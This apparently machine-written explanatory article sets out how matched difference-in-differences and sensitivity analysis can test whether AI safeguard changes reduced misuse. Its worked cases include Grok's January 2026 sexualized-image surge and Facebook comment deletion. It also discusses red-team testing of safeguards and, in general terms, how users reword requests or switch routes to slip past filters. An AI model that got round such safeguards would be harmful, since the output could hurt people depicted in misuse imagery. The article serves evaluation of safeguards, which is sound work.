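# Matched difference-in-differences with sensitivity analysis for judging whether an AI safeguard change reduced misuse

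## Why a fall in misuse is hard to credit to a safeguard

Companies that run AI systems such as chatbots and image generators restrict how people can use them, and they often change those restrictions. A safeguard change is a change, made on a known date, to what an AI system refuses, filters, monitors or restricts, such as a stricter filter or a rule that only paying users may generate images. When recorded misuse falls afterwards, the company has a reason to credit the change, but regulators and outside researchers may reasonably ask whether misuse would have fallen anyway.

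Matched difference-in-differences with sensitivity analysis is a statistical method for judging from records, without an experiment, whether a safeguard reduced misuse. The analyst compares the change in misuse among users who received the safeguard with the change among similar users who did not, then works out how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain the result away. Difference-in-differences (DiD) is one of the most popular ways to estimate causal effects in the social sciences without an experiment, according to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023). The paper's example is public health insurance, which some American states expanded and others did not.

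An episode from January 2026 shows the difficulty. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and interest in the feature surged. Many users asked Grok to remove the clothes of women and children in photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. On 8 January X limited the feature to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The share of sampled images that showed people in minimal attire also fell, from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January, according to *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026).

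The limit surely had some effect, since most users could no longer make images through the X account, but it is unclear how much of the fall it explains. The surge had begun with one celebrity's joke, and such trends can fade on their own. Several governments had also opened investigations, and X announced a second restriction, on images of real people in revealing clothing, in the same week as AI Forensics' later sample. Reports also differed on the scope of the first change. Nolan (2026) wrote that Grok's image generation was restricted to subscribers, while Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone Grok app still made pictures for people who did not pay.

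### Kinds of safeguard and kinds of misuse

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups the controls its members use on their own systems into four types. Capability limits keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for instance by removing documents from its training data. Behavioural training teaches the model to refuse. Detection and intervention rely largely on classifiers, models that label text or images as acceptable or not. These check what the user sends (input classifiers) and what the system is about to return (output classifiers). Access controls determine who may use which features, through identity checks, tiers of access or staged release.

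Enforcement can escalate within a single product. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes classifiers that monitor conversations in real time. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Anthropic can also warn users who repeatedly break its rules and, in severe cases, close their accounts.

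Some of these families are easier to evaluate than others. New training reaches every user of the model on the day of its release, which leaves no comparison group. A filter or an access limit operates outside the model, so a company can switch it on for only some accounts. Timing can also be a problem, because some developers patch continuously, and a classifier retrained every night has no single "before" period. Evaluation is harder still for outsiders. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit of 13 providers, found none whose public documentation let a reader fully connect a published safety evaluation to the system that users actually reach.

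Whether misuse fell also depends on what is counted. Attempted misuse is a request that the company's policy forbids. Completed misuse is such a request that the system fulfils. Harm may follow later, when somebody uses the output against another person. These three may not rise and fall together. An output classifier may halve completed misuse while attempts rise, because blocked users rephrase and try again. A ban cuts attempts from one account but may not stop the person behind it. A company's logs contain little about harm, because most of it happens elsewhere.

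The misuse rate is the number of recorded policy-violating uses divided by a stated amount of use, such as account-weeks (one account open for one week). It depends heavily on the definition of a violation. For the Grok surge, Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualized imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, also counted men and children, used a sample of 20,000 images from slightly different dates, and estimated about 65%. A study of change over time could use either definition, as long as it kept the same one throughout.

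### What red-team scores measure

Before releasing a system, developers usually test its safeguards with a red team, a group of people whose job is to get around them. If the red team succeeds half as often against a new filter, real misuse may not fall by half. The most careful attempt to connect red-team success with real misuse makes the reasons fairly clear.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a hypothetical developer might give that its AI assistant is safe. Experts first compile harmful requests that represent one path to large-scale harm. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to fulfill these requests, and the developer plots the number fulfilled against the hours each member spent trying to evade the safeguards. Banning accounts would make the test very slow, so the developer instead tells members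 when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A separate team has estimated this penalty by looking for ways past the identity checks.

The product of all this is a cost in time. To turn it into a risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, in which

expected harm per year = a × d × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of misuse attempts in a year, d is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long the people who try are willing to persist. An "attempt" is a novice's effort of more than two weeks to cause large-scale harm, much more than a single forbidden request in a platform's logs. Safeguards change only p(t). Someone who sends Q harmful requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion.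 With invented numbers, 100 requests at 5 a day take 20 days. If evasion adds 40 days, people have to persist until day 60 for the chance of success they would have had on day 20, and those who give up sooner never reach it.

The red team supplies E(r), while the number of attempts, the damage and the willingness to persist come from expert judgement. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, calls the uplift model the "critical link" between safeguard performance and overall risk. This implies that the test results alone do not establish the overall risk.

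The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts each year. That simplification is sensible for setting an upper bound on risk, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, that all of them can be made conservative, and that the whole is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". But on a live platform, a safeguard change may alter the number of attempts. Some people stop trying, others move to a competitor, and a few arrive because they have heard about the new filter and want to beat it. A conservative upper bound on the remaining risk also doesn't measure a fall, since the bound can be far above the true risk both before and after the change.

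Red teams differ from ordinary misusers by design. Clymer and colleagues want members who are more competent than the novices they stand in for and who earn large sums for success. The requests are also chosen, as in most laboratory work. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences, uses adversarial prompts generated by a search and a grading rubric to decide which ones count as a breach. The mix of requests on a platform can be quite different. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new filter cuts red-team success from 40 tries in 100 to 10, a reduction of three quarters. Suppose also that the platform records 20 violations per 10,000 account-weeks, and that 16 of them involve a trick that the red team never tried and the filter does not catch. The filter then removes three quarters of the other 4, so the rate falls from 20 to 17, a drop of only 15%.

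Red-teaming is still useful because it finds weaknesses before outsiders do, which records of past misuse cannot. But it doesn't measure a safeguard's effect on real-world misuse, and evidence of that effect is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its second key update, attributed the uncertainty about safeguards' overall effectiveness to a shortage of shared metrics and methods for judging their real-world performance. Three months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still listed uneven real-world evidence as a gap.

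### Why before and after is not enough

A company can use its own records to compare misuse before and after a safeguard change. In an invented example, a platform has free and paid accounts, and the free accounts receive a stricter filter. Their misuse rate falls from 12 to 7 violations per 10,000 account-weeks. We assume for now that a violation means completed misuse and that the company detects it equally well in both periods. The before-and-after estimate is 7 − 12 = −5 violations per 10,000 account-weeks.

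That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two dates. A television report about a jailbreak (a trick for getting round safeguards) may have led thousands of curious people to try it in the weeks before the filter, and they may since have lost interest. The company may have released a new model ten days after the filter whose training made it refuse more, in which case the model caused some of the fall. Season also matters wherever many users are students. If the policy forbids ghost-written coursework, a filter introduced in mid-June will seem very effective because term has ended.

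A peak that would have subsided anyway is a harder problem, because the peak is often why the company acted. X imposed its limit on the ninth day of a surge. Suppose a platform's weekly misuse rate varies between 6 and 12 around an average of 9, with no trend and each week independent of the last. If the managers tighten the filter after a week at 12, the best forecast for the following week is 9 even if the filter has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes any measure that a company takes in response to bad numbers look more effective than it is.

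Such causes can also hide a real effect. Press coverage of a new filter may attract people who want to break it, and the misuse rate may then hold steady even though the filter blocks many attempts.

### The comparison with unaffected users

It helps to say exactly what an effect would be. In the potential-outcomes framework, each account i has two possible misuse rates in period t: Yᵢₜ(1) if it receives the safeguard change and Yᵢₜ(0) if it does not. The effect on that account is the difference between them, and nobody ever observes both. Write D = 1 for the treated group, the accounts that received the change, and D = 0 for the control group, the accounts that did not. Period 1 is before the change and period 2 after it. The quantity of interest is the average effect on the treated group,

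ATT = E[Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) | D = 1],

where E[ · | D = 1] means the average over treated accounts. For the invented platform, E[Y₂(1) | D = 1] is 7. The missing piece is the rate that free accounts would have had in period 2 with the old filter.

Difference-in-differences (DiD) estimates how the misuse rate would have changed without the new filter by using the change among accounts that kept the old one. Paid accounts kept the old filter, and their rate fell from 6 to 5.

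| Invented example: violations per 10,000 account-weeks | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free accounts (treated) | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Paid accounts (control) | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −4 |

With Ȳ for an average observed rate, the formula is

DiD = (Ȳ treated, after − Ȳ treated, before) − (Ȳ control, after − Ȳ control, before)

= (7 − 12) − (5 − 6) = −4.

If free accounts had followed the paid ones, they would have fallen from 12 to 11. They fell to 7, so the filter is credited with the additional drop of 4.

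Everything hangs on that "if". The assumption behind it is parallel trends: without the safeguard change, the average misuse rate in both groups would have moved by the same amount. In symbols,

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0].

The left side contains the unobserved rate, so no data can confirm the equation directly, although data from earlier periods can make it more or less believable. Roth and colleagues point out that the method also requires that the change had no effect before it began. Announcing the change two weeks ahead could violate that condition if free users rushed to submit forbidden requests before it took effect. One account's treatment must also not affect another's outcome, a condition that fails if blocked users buy a subscription and continue their misuse there.

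"The same amount" here means the same absolute change. The paid rate fell by 1, which was a sixth of its starting value. If the free rate would have fallen by the same proportion without the filter, it would have gone from 12 to 10, and the filter's effect would be −3. Choosing between the two assumptions requires a judgement about how misuse behaves, and the choice matters more when the groups' starting rates are further apart.

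Roth and colleagues give a simple model under which parallel trends holds:

Yᵢₜ(0) = αᵢ + φₜ + εᵢₜ.

The term αᵢ is whatever is permanently different about account i, φₜ is whatever affects all accounts equally in period t, and εᵢₜ is the rest, whose average must not depend on the group. Subtracting before from after removes αᵢ. It therefore doesn't bias the estimate if free accounts had twice as much misuse as paid ones to begin with, or even if the company chose them for the stricter filter because of such a lasting difference. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes φₜ, such as the effect of a season or a news story that changes misuse equally in both groups.

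What survives is any cause that moves the groups by different amounts. In general,

DiD = ATT + (the treated group's change without the safeguard − the control group's change).

Suppose the end of term would have lowered the free rate by 3 without the new filter, because students mostly use free accounts, while the paid rate fell by 1. The bracket is then −3 − (−1) = −2, and the true effect is −2, half the estimate. Regression to the mean can bias the estimate in the same way. If the company picked free accounts because of an unusually bad month, their rate was likely to drop anyway, but the paid rate was not. On X, paying users kept the image feature for some days after others lost it, but they would be a poor control group if the craze set off by a celebrity's joke drew, and then lost, far more non-paying users, as may well have happened.

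Matching reduces this danger by comparing free and paid accounts that are similar in age, volume of use, past violations and other traits recorded in the platform's logs, so that fewer causes can make their misuse diverge. Sensitivity analysis addresses causes missing from the logs. It uses a single number, Γ (gamma), to measure how strongly such a cause would have to influence which accounts were treated before it could explain the estimated effect.

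## Where the comparison group comes from

Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group of users whom the safeguard change did not reach. How users were selected for the change, which statisticians call the assignment mechanism, matters because it may be connected to how their misuse was about to change. There is no connection if the company chose users at random, but there almost certainly is one if it tightened the filter only for accounts that had just caused trouble.

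The most trustworthy assignment mechanism is a random rollout, followed by a cut-off on a classifier's score, release by region, release by subscription tier or product, and finally the users' own choice. This order is rough, because a regional release that follows an engineering schedule may give a better comparison than a score cut-off that users have learned to evade.

If a company switches every user in the world on the same date, there is no mechanism to rank and no control group. With φₜ again for the influences common to all accounts, the records then contain only

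average change = (φ₂ − φ₁) + ATT,

which is one known number and two unknown ones. Users who never send forbidden requests can't fill the gap, since their misuse is zero before and after whatever happens. An analyst could forecast the missing rate from earlier weeks, or use a kind of misuse that the filter does not target, such as spam when the filter is for malware. But then the estimate depends on the forecast being right, or on spam and malware requests rising and falling together.

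### Random rollouts and holdouts

A company can switch on a new filter for a random half of its accounts, or for all accounts except a small random holdout group that keeps the old filter for a few weeks. Random assignment doesn't depend on who the users are or what they were about to do, so the parallel trends assumption holds by design.

The groups can still differ by chance, particularly because misuse is rare. Suppose the invented platform has a million free accounts and holds out 5% of them for four weeks, which makes 200,000 account-weeks. At the old filter's rate of 11 violations per 10,000 account-weeks, the holdout should produce about 220 violations. If violations are independent, the measured rate will fall between about 9.5 and 12.5 in 19 cases out of 20, which is precise enough to distinguish 11 from the 7 seen under the new filter. Keeping the holdout on the old filter would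 allow about 80 violations that the new filter would have prevented.

Users can also spoil the comparison by what they do after the draw. Blocked users may abandon their accounts and open new ones, some of which land in the holdout. With a 5% holdout, somebody who opens 20 accounts has a 64% chance of getting at least one with the old filter. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023), a study of Facebook, gives two reasons why randomizing moderation is hard. The first is that malicious users could exploit the random gaps to post harmful content. The second is ethical, because leaving some users unmoderated leaves up material that may hurt other people.

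The strength of the ethical objection depends on the misuse. Few people would mind withholding a filter against ghost-written coursework from some accounts for a month, but withholding a filter against sexual images of real people would be very hard to defend. Releasing the filter in random order sometimes avoids the objection. If engineers need three weeks to bring a filter to every account anyway, randomizing the order doesn't deliberately delay anyone's protection.

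### Score thresholds

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues got around the difficulty by using a rule that Facebook already applied. A classifier scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the policy on violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments above one threshold from readers who keep the default view, and it deletes comments above a second, higher threshold and warns the people who wrote them. A comment just above the deletion threshold is much like one just below it, but only the first is likely to be deleted. Comparing what the two commenters do next therefore comes close to an experiment, and this method is called a regression discontinuity design.

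Facebook's design is "fuzzy" because the line is not absolute. Users can report a comment that scored below it, and other systems can spare one that scored above it. The estimate allows for this by dividing one jump by another:

effect of deletion = (jump in later violations at the threshold) ÷ (jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of comments deleted jumps from 10% to 70% at the line, and that the average number of later violations per author drops from 0.30 to 0.24. Only 60% of the comments are deleted because they crossed the line, so those comments must account for the whole drop. The effect is therefore −0.06 ÷ 0.60 = −0.10 violations per deletion.

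The data were 412 million public comments by 1.3 million adult users in the United States, written in English between June and August 2022. For each user, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took the first comment within 0.05 of a threshold and gave more weight to comments closer to it. They then counted what the user wrote over the next 7 to 28 days, and how often Facebook hid or deleted it.

Among people with no recent violation, deleting a comment reduced the number of later hidings and deletions by 0.12 over seven days, against an average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. They also wrote 4.6 fewer comments, against an average of 13. That works out to roughly 18 interventions per 1,000 comments without deletion and 13 with it, so part of the early improvement came from people writing less. After 28 days, the effect on commenting was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the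 effect on violations had, if anything, grown (to 0.19). Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in the same thread if the thread had 20 or fewer comments beforehand. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author or on others in the thread.

These estimates are unusually credible for a live platform, but they measure something narrower than whether a safeguard change reduced misuse. They apply only to comments near the threshold. As Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out, they also compare deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing, so they may understate the effect of deletion. The warning came with the deletion, so the design cannot separate their effects.

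The comparison would also fail if users could adjust their requests to score just below the refusal threshold. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user knows immediately, and a persistent user can reword it until it passes. Requests just below the threshold would then come disproportionately from determined users, whose misuse was likely to continue anyway. Using only each user's first borderline request, as the Facebook study did with comments, probably limits this problem.

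When a company moves a blocking threshold, accounts just below the new threshold can serve as the control group for difference-in-differences. Suppose the invented platform starts blocking requests that score above 0.80 instead of 0.90. Accounts whose highest score before the change was between 0.80 and 0.85 would now have that request blocked if they repeated it, while accounts between 0.75 and 0.80 would not. The two groups should be fairly similar, though the higher-scoring group was selected for more extreme behaviour and may drift back further towards its usual behaviour.

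### Release by region

Many companies launch features in some countries before others, and they could release a safeguard the same way. The petition site Change.org, which introduced an AI tool for drafting petitions in 2023, is a good model. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) measured the tool's effects on writing style and public support. Measuring a safeguard's effect on misuse poses the same problems.

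The United States, Britain and Canada received the tool in full on 2 October 2023, eleven weeks before Australia. Corpus and colleagues confirmed the dates with Change.org's staff and compared the three countries with Australia over those eleven weeks and the 65 weeks before the company began testing. The typical petition grew by about 54 words from a starting length of 110. The share of petitions that attracted a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to +1.3, so there was no clear change in support. The study counted everyone with access to the tool as treated, whether or not they used it. The same rule makes sense for safeguards, because only users who try something a filter catches will run into it.

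Change.org tested the tool on some of its users during the 26 weeks between the two periods. Such a test would ordinarily provide the best comparison, but Corpus and colleagues had to leave those weeks out because they did not know which users had the tool or how many did. An outside evaluator of a safeguard would have the same problem without the company's list of who received it.

New Zealand and India also received the tool late, but their petitions had followed different trends beforehand, so the main analysis used only Australia as a control. The number of people writing petitions had followed a different trend in Australia before the launch, so for that outcome Corpus and colleagues used a statistical forecast instead. Two regions can therefore be comparable in what users write but not in how many users write. An analyst of misuse would have to check that the regions are comparable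 on the misuse rate itself, separately for each kind of violation.

Regions diverge for ordinary reasons such as local news, new laws and school calendars. From October to December, British students are in the middle of term while Australian schools are finishing their year, so ghost-written coursework would probably fall in Australia even if the filter didn't change. The company's choice of region can also cause problems if it starts where misuse is worst. Users switched together also share local shocks, so a study of four countries has only four groups, however many users it includes, and this limits its statistical certainty.

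A state law recently led to a regional safeguard change in an AI product. Minnesota banned AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, effective 1 August 2026. xAI told the court it had disabled that capability for users in the state and had put Minnesota-specific restrictions on its image generator, Grok Imagine (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*). Users in Wisconsin or Iowa could serve as the control group. The timing helps the comparison because the legislature had passed the law in May (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*), and xAI did not choose the date in response to a week of high misuse in Minnesota.

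The case has weaknesses. xAI sued five days before the law took effect, and the publicity may have changed what people in Minnesota tried to do. Some could also have disguised their location. A federal appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), so there are about nine weeks of data from while it was in force. If xAI lifted the restrictions afterwards, an analyst could test their effect again by checking whether misuse in Minnesota rose relative to its neighbours.

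The only figure so far comes from xAI, which reported that moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users increased by more than 10%. This could be because a stricter filter blocked more of the same requests, or because people sent more forbidden requests. The figure measures only how often the filter acted, and Ticong gives no comparable figure for other states.

### Subscription tiers, separate products and users' own choice

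The running example compares free accounts with paid ones, which is a fairly weak comparison. People who pay for a chatbot often use it for work, and the company can identify them more easily if they break the rules. News about a new jailbreak may draw in thousands of curious free users but hardly any subscribers. Comparing different products from the same company has similar drawbacks, since people choose an app partly for what it lets them do.

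Users can also change tier in response to the safeguard. Suppose the invented platform has 200,000 paid accounts, and some blocked free users subscribe and together commit 40 violations a week from their paid accounts. The paid rate then ends at 7 per 10,000 account-weeks instead of 5. If the free rate still ends at 7, the estimate becomes (7 − 12) − (7 − 6) = −6 instead of −4, so the filter looks more effective because some misuse moved into the control group. The analyst can prevent this by assigning every account to the tier it had before the company announced the change, and by linking old and new accounts that belong to the same person.

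The weakest comparison is between users who chose a safeguard and users who did not. For example, a chatbot might offer a strict mode that parents or schools can switch on. A school that switches it on in March may be reacting to catching a dozen pupils cheating in February. It has probably also lectured its pupils, and February was probably an unusually bad month. Misuse at that school would have fallen even without strict mode, and records from a school that did not switch it on are a poor guide to how much. The platform's logs are unlikely to contain the reason for the decision, so using them to match schools may not help much.

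### Grok in January 2026

X's measures against sexualized images combined several of these mechanisms within a week. They followed a surge in such images. During one 24-hour period of the surge, Grok's public account posted about 6,700 images an hour that researcher Genevieve Oh classed as sexually suggestive or nudifying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

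X then took three steps, each of which left some users out.

| Date | Step | Treated | Possible control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying users may request images from the Grok account | Non-paying users of X | Paying users of X |
| 14 January | The Grok account may not edit images of real people into revealing clothing | All users of the account | Users of the standalone Grok app and website |
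| 14 January | Geoblock on images of real people in bikinis or underwear | Users where such images are illegal | Users elsewhere |

Conger and colleagues date the first step to 8 January and AI Forensics to 9 January. TechSpot reported that this step stopped free users only when they asked for an image by replying publicly to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing on a picture in X's app. The Associated Press confirmed on 15 January that free users still had an "Edit image" button, according to PBS. A comparison of paying and non-paying users would therefore need each account's total across all these routes. Counting only the Grok account's replies would show that the limit stopped nearly all non-paying users, which is true by definition and reveals little about how much misuse stopped.

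In two samples taken by AI Forensics, a European research organization, the share of minimal-attire images fell from 53% to below 10%. The first sample contained 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Between the two samples, verified users, whom AI Forensics treats as paying users, went from making 22% of the images to virtually all of them.

That change in who was using the feature could in principle explain the whole fall. Let v be the share of minimal-attire images among those that verified users requested in the first sample, and u the share among everybody else's. If the 22% and the 53% describe the same images,

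0.22v + 0.78u = 0.53.

If v was 10%, then u was about 65%, and removing the non-paying users would have brought the overall share down to 10% even if no paying user changed their behaviour and X added no filter. If v was 53%, the same as everyone else's, the change of users explains none of the drop and something else caused it. The true value of v may well lie between the two. AI Forensics' brief does not split its samples this way, but a researcher with the data could compare verified users in December with verified users in January. They would also have to exclude people who subscribed to keep the feature.

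The rule on images of real people does not easily explain the fall either. X announced it on 14 January, and AI Forensics' second sample dates from that day and the day before. AI Forensics reads the fall as a sign that X had put some safeguards in place, which is plausible, since a company may switch on a filter before announcing it. But an evaluator who does not know the start date cannot divide the data into before and after. The two samples are also almost two weeks apart, with no measurements between them to show whether the share dropped suddenly on 9 January or declined gradually as people lost interest.

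For the second step, the standalone app and website could serve as a control group, because Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not extend to them. Using them would be difficult. Only xAI could measure the app's misuse rate, because its images are private unless somebody shares them. AI Forensics also found that Grok's own site produced far more explicit material than the account on X. That higher starting level would not by itself bias difference-in-differences, but the estimate would exaggerate the effect if people moved to the app once X refused them, because misuse in the control group would rise. The result would also depend on how misuse is defined. Conger and colleagues noted that after the new rule Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, so a count of bikinis would fall by more than a count of sexualized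 images.

The geoblock seems the most promising of the three because it resembles a regional rollout, though X did not choose the places at random. X's statement, which DW quoted, said the block would apply "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", and TechSpot named Britain as one. The British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation on 12 January, two days before the announcement, which may have made British users more cautious. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether, so their users could not serve in either group. The rule for the Grok account also changed worldwide on the day of the geoblock, so the comparison could at best isolate what the geoblock added to that change.

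An analyst with X's internal logs could probably learn most by comparing paying and non-paying accounts that had made images before 31 December, hour by hour from the first limit until the next measure took effect. This would exclude people the craze brought in, but it would not remove the craze's effect on existing users, and the window would be five or six days at most. The public figures alone are not enough to determine how much of the fall came from the limit on non-paying users, from filters or from fading interest.

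### Published studies and company figures

No published study appears to have applied matched difference-in-differences with Rosenbaum-style bounds to a change in an AI system's safeguards, although companies may have done so privately. The most similar study is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), which examines what happened to online requests for sexual deepfakes after the United States passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove such images when asked. It uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected forums that matches the affected forum's past as closely as possible.

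On the message board 4chan, a section for adult requests received on average about 3,294 more posts than its synthetic control, and 86% of the posts the study sampled were requests for sexual images of people who had not consented. The study concludes that the law increased the number of posts, but the evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.10. The test ranks the section's divergence against that of unaffected sections, and with ten sections in the ranking, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.10. The result is still a useful warning that requests for deepfakes might go up after a restriction. But the study evaluates a law, not a safeguard, and it has no matched users and no Γ.

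Official and company statements about Grok rest on weaker comparisons. In January 2026 the North Carolina Department of Justice stated that xAI's measures "appear to have reduced the number of sexualized images", but it cited no control group for this before-and-after judgement. X said in November that it had acted promptly earlier in the year to tighten Grok Imagine's protections, but the passages quoted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) contain no misuse figures from before or after. A *Wired* investigation described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) found that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website in June. This shows that the safeguards were incomplete, but not whether they reduced misuse or by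 how much.

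## Matching accounts across groups and periods

After a company finds users whom a safeguard change did not reach, an analyst still has to decide which of them to compare with which treated users. On the invented platform, matching means comparing free accounts with paid ones that have similar covariates, which are traits such as age, country and volume of use. *Matching Methods*, an online textbook chapter, takes a broad definition from Stuart (2010), which counts as matching any method that tries to give the treated and control groups the same distribution of covariates.

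### How matching works

The simplest approach is to compute a distance between accounts and pair those that are close. With two covariates, account age and requests per week, the distance between two accounts could be

distance = ((age₁ − age₂) ÷ SD of age)² + ((requests₁ − requests₂) ÷ SD of requests)².

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a trait varies. Dividing by it puts months and requests on a common scale. Suppose the standard deviations are 12 months and 10 requests, and a free account is 24 months old and sends 30 requests a week. A paid account that is 20 months old and sends 32 requests is at a distance of 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15. A second paid account that is 24 months old but sends 45 requests is at a distance of 2.25, so it is a much worse match.

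Pairing accounts one at a time can use up the good controls early and leave later accounts with poor matches. *Patterns of Effects and Sensitivity Analysis for Differences-in-Differences* (Keele, Small and colleagues, 2019) combines matching, difference-in-differences and sensitivity analysis in one method. It recommends matching with an optimization algorithm that considers all possible pairs together.

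Some traits need exact matching, which pairs a free account in Brazil only with a paid account in Brazil. Exact matching on many traits leaves some free accounts without partners, since 50 countries, ten age bands and ten bands of use make 5,000 combinations, many of which will contain no paid account. Fine balance is a looser rule that requires the totals to agree but lets individual pairs differ. If 300 of 1,000 matched free accounts use a phone, then 300 of the matched paid accounts must as well, but a phone user may be paired with a desktop user. In cardinality matching, which Keele and colleagues use, the analyst sets limits on how far the two groups may differ, and an algorithm finds the largest set of pairs within those limits.

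Matches are rarely perfect. Heng, Shen and Wang (2023), in *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that exact matching on every trait is rare when there are several traits or continuous ones, and that the remaining imbalance is itself a source of bias. Analysts therefore check the match with a balance table, which lists for each covariate the standardized difference:

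(treated mean − control mean) ÷ standard deviation.

In a survey of German workers, one of the datasets that Keele and colleagues matched, matching reduced the difference in the share of civil servants from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.04. Balance on some other traits got slightly worse, including sex (from 0.01 to 0.09), because the algorithm only had to keep each trait's difference within its limit. No difference exceeded 0.10 after matching.

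Difference-in-differences can remove some of the bias that remains after matching, because it subtracts any lasting difference in misuse between the groups. *Statistical matching for conservation science*, an introductory review, reports that combining matching with another method tends to give more accurate estimates than using one method alone.

The analyst should match accounts without looking at the outcomes. Someone who could see the misuse figures might try twenty reasonable matches and keep the one with the largest fall, and the usual tests of statistical significance would then mean very little. Keele and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer matching to regression, where the adjustment and the estimate usually come from the same calculation. A company can enforce this by leaving the misuse column out of the analyst's file until the match is final.

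### The three matches

Keele and colleagues applied their method to a cut in German sick pay that exempted unionized workers, and to Wisconsin's introduction of voter registration on election day, with Illinois as the control. Both datasets contain different people before and after the change, so a match has to make four groups alike (treated and control, before and after). Keele and colleagues build the match in three steps.

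Suppose the invented platform introduced its filter on 1 April, and the analyst has one sample of accounts from March and another from May. The steps are then:

1. Match free accounts to paid accounts within the March sample.
2. Match free accounts to paid accounts within the May sample.
3. Match each March pair to a similar May pair.

The result is a set of matched quadruples, each with a free and a paid account from March and a free and a paid account from May. Each quadruple gives its own small difference-in-differences,

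D = (free, May − paid, May) − (free, March − paid, March),

and the estimate is the average of D over all the quadruples. If the free accounts in one quadruple had 2 violations in March and 1 in May, and the paid accounts had 1 in each month, D is (1 − 1) − (2 − 1) = −1.

Standard software matches single units, so to match pairs to pairs, Keele and colleagues average each covariate within a pair and then treat the pair as a single unit. A March pair of accounts aged 10 and 12 months averages 11 months and would match a May pair with about the same average. Averages work only if the first two matches were close, because accounts aged 1 and 21 months also average 11. Categories such as country have no meaningful average, so Keele and colleagues use exact matching or fine balance for them.

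It may seem that the first two matches are enough, since they already make free and paid accounts alike in each month. But the mix of accounts can change between months, and the gap in misuse between free and paid users may be wider for some kinds of account than for others. Suppose the filter has no effect at all, and the invented misuse rates, per 10,000 account-weeks, are the same in both months:

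| Invented example | Free | Paid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Older accounts | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In March, after some press coverage, half of the matched pairs are new accounts. The free accounts therefore have 12 violations per 10,000 account-weeks and the paid accounts have 6, a gap of 6. By May only a quarter of the pairs are new, so the rates fall to 8 and 4 and the gap to 4. The difference-in-differences estimate is 4 − 6 = −2, so a useless filter appears to have prevented 2 violations per 10,000 account-weeks, even though the matching within each month was perfect. Matching new pairs to new pairs and older pairs to older pairs across the two months makes the gap the same in both, and the estimate becomes zero.

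Matching pairs to pairs discards some of the data. In the German study, the first two matches produced 356 pairs from before the cut and 474 from after it. The pair-to-pair match left 331 quadruples, which use about 80% of those pairs. In the election study, 1,427 pairs from 1972 and 1,718 from 1980 became 938 quadruples, which use about 60% of the pairs. The 1972 and 1980 pairs were hard to match because their incomes differed by 1.27 standard deviations, far more than incomes differed between the two states in either year. Matching reduced the difference to 0.05.

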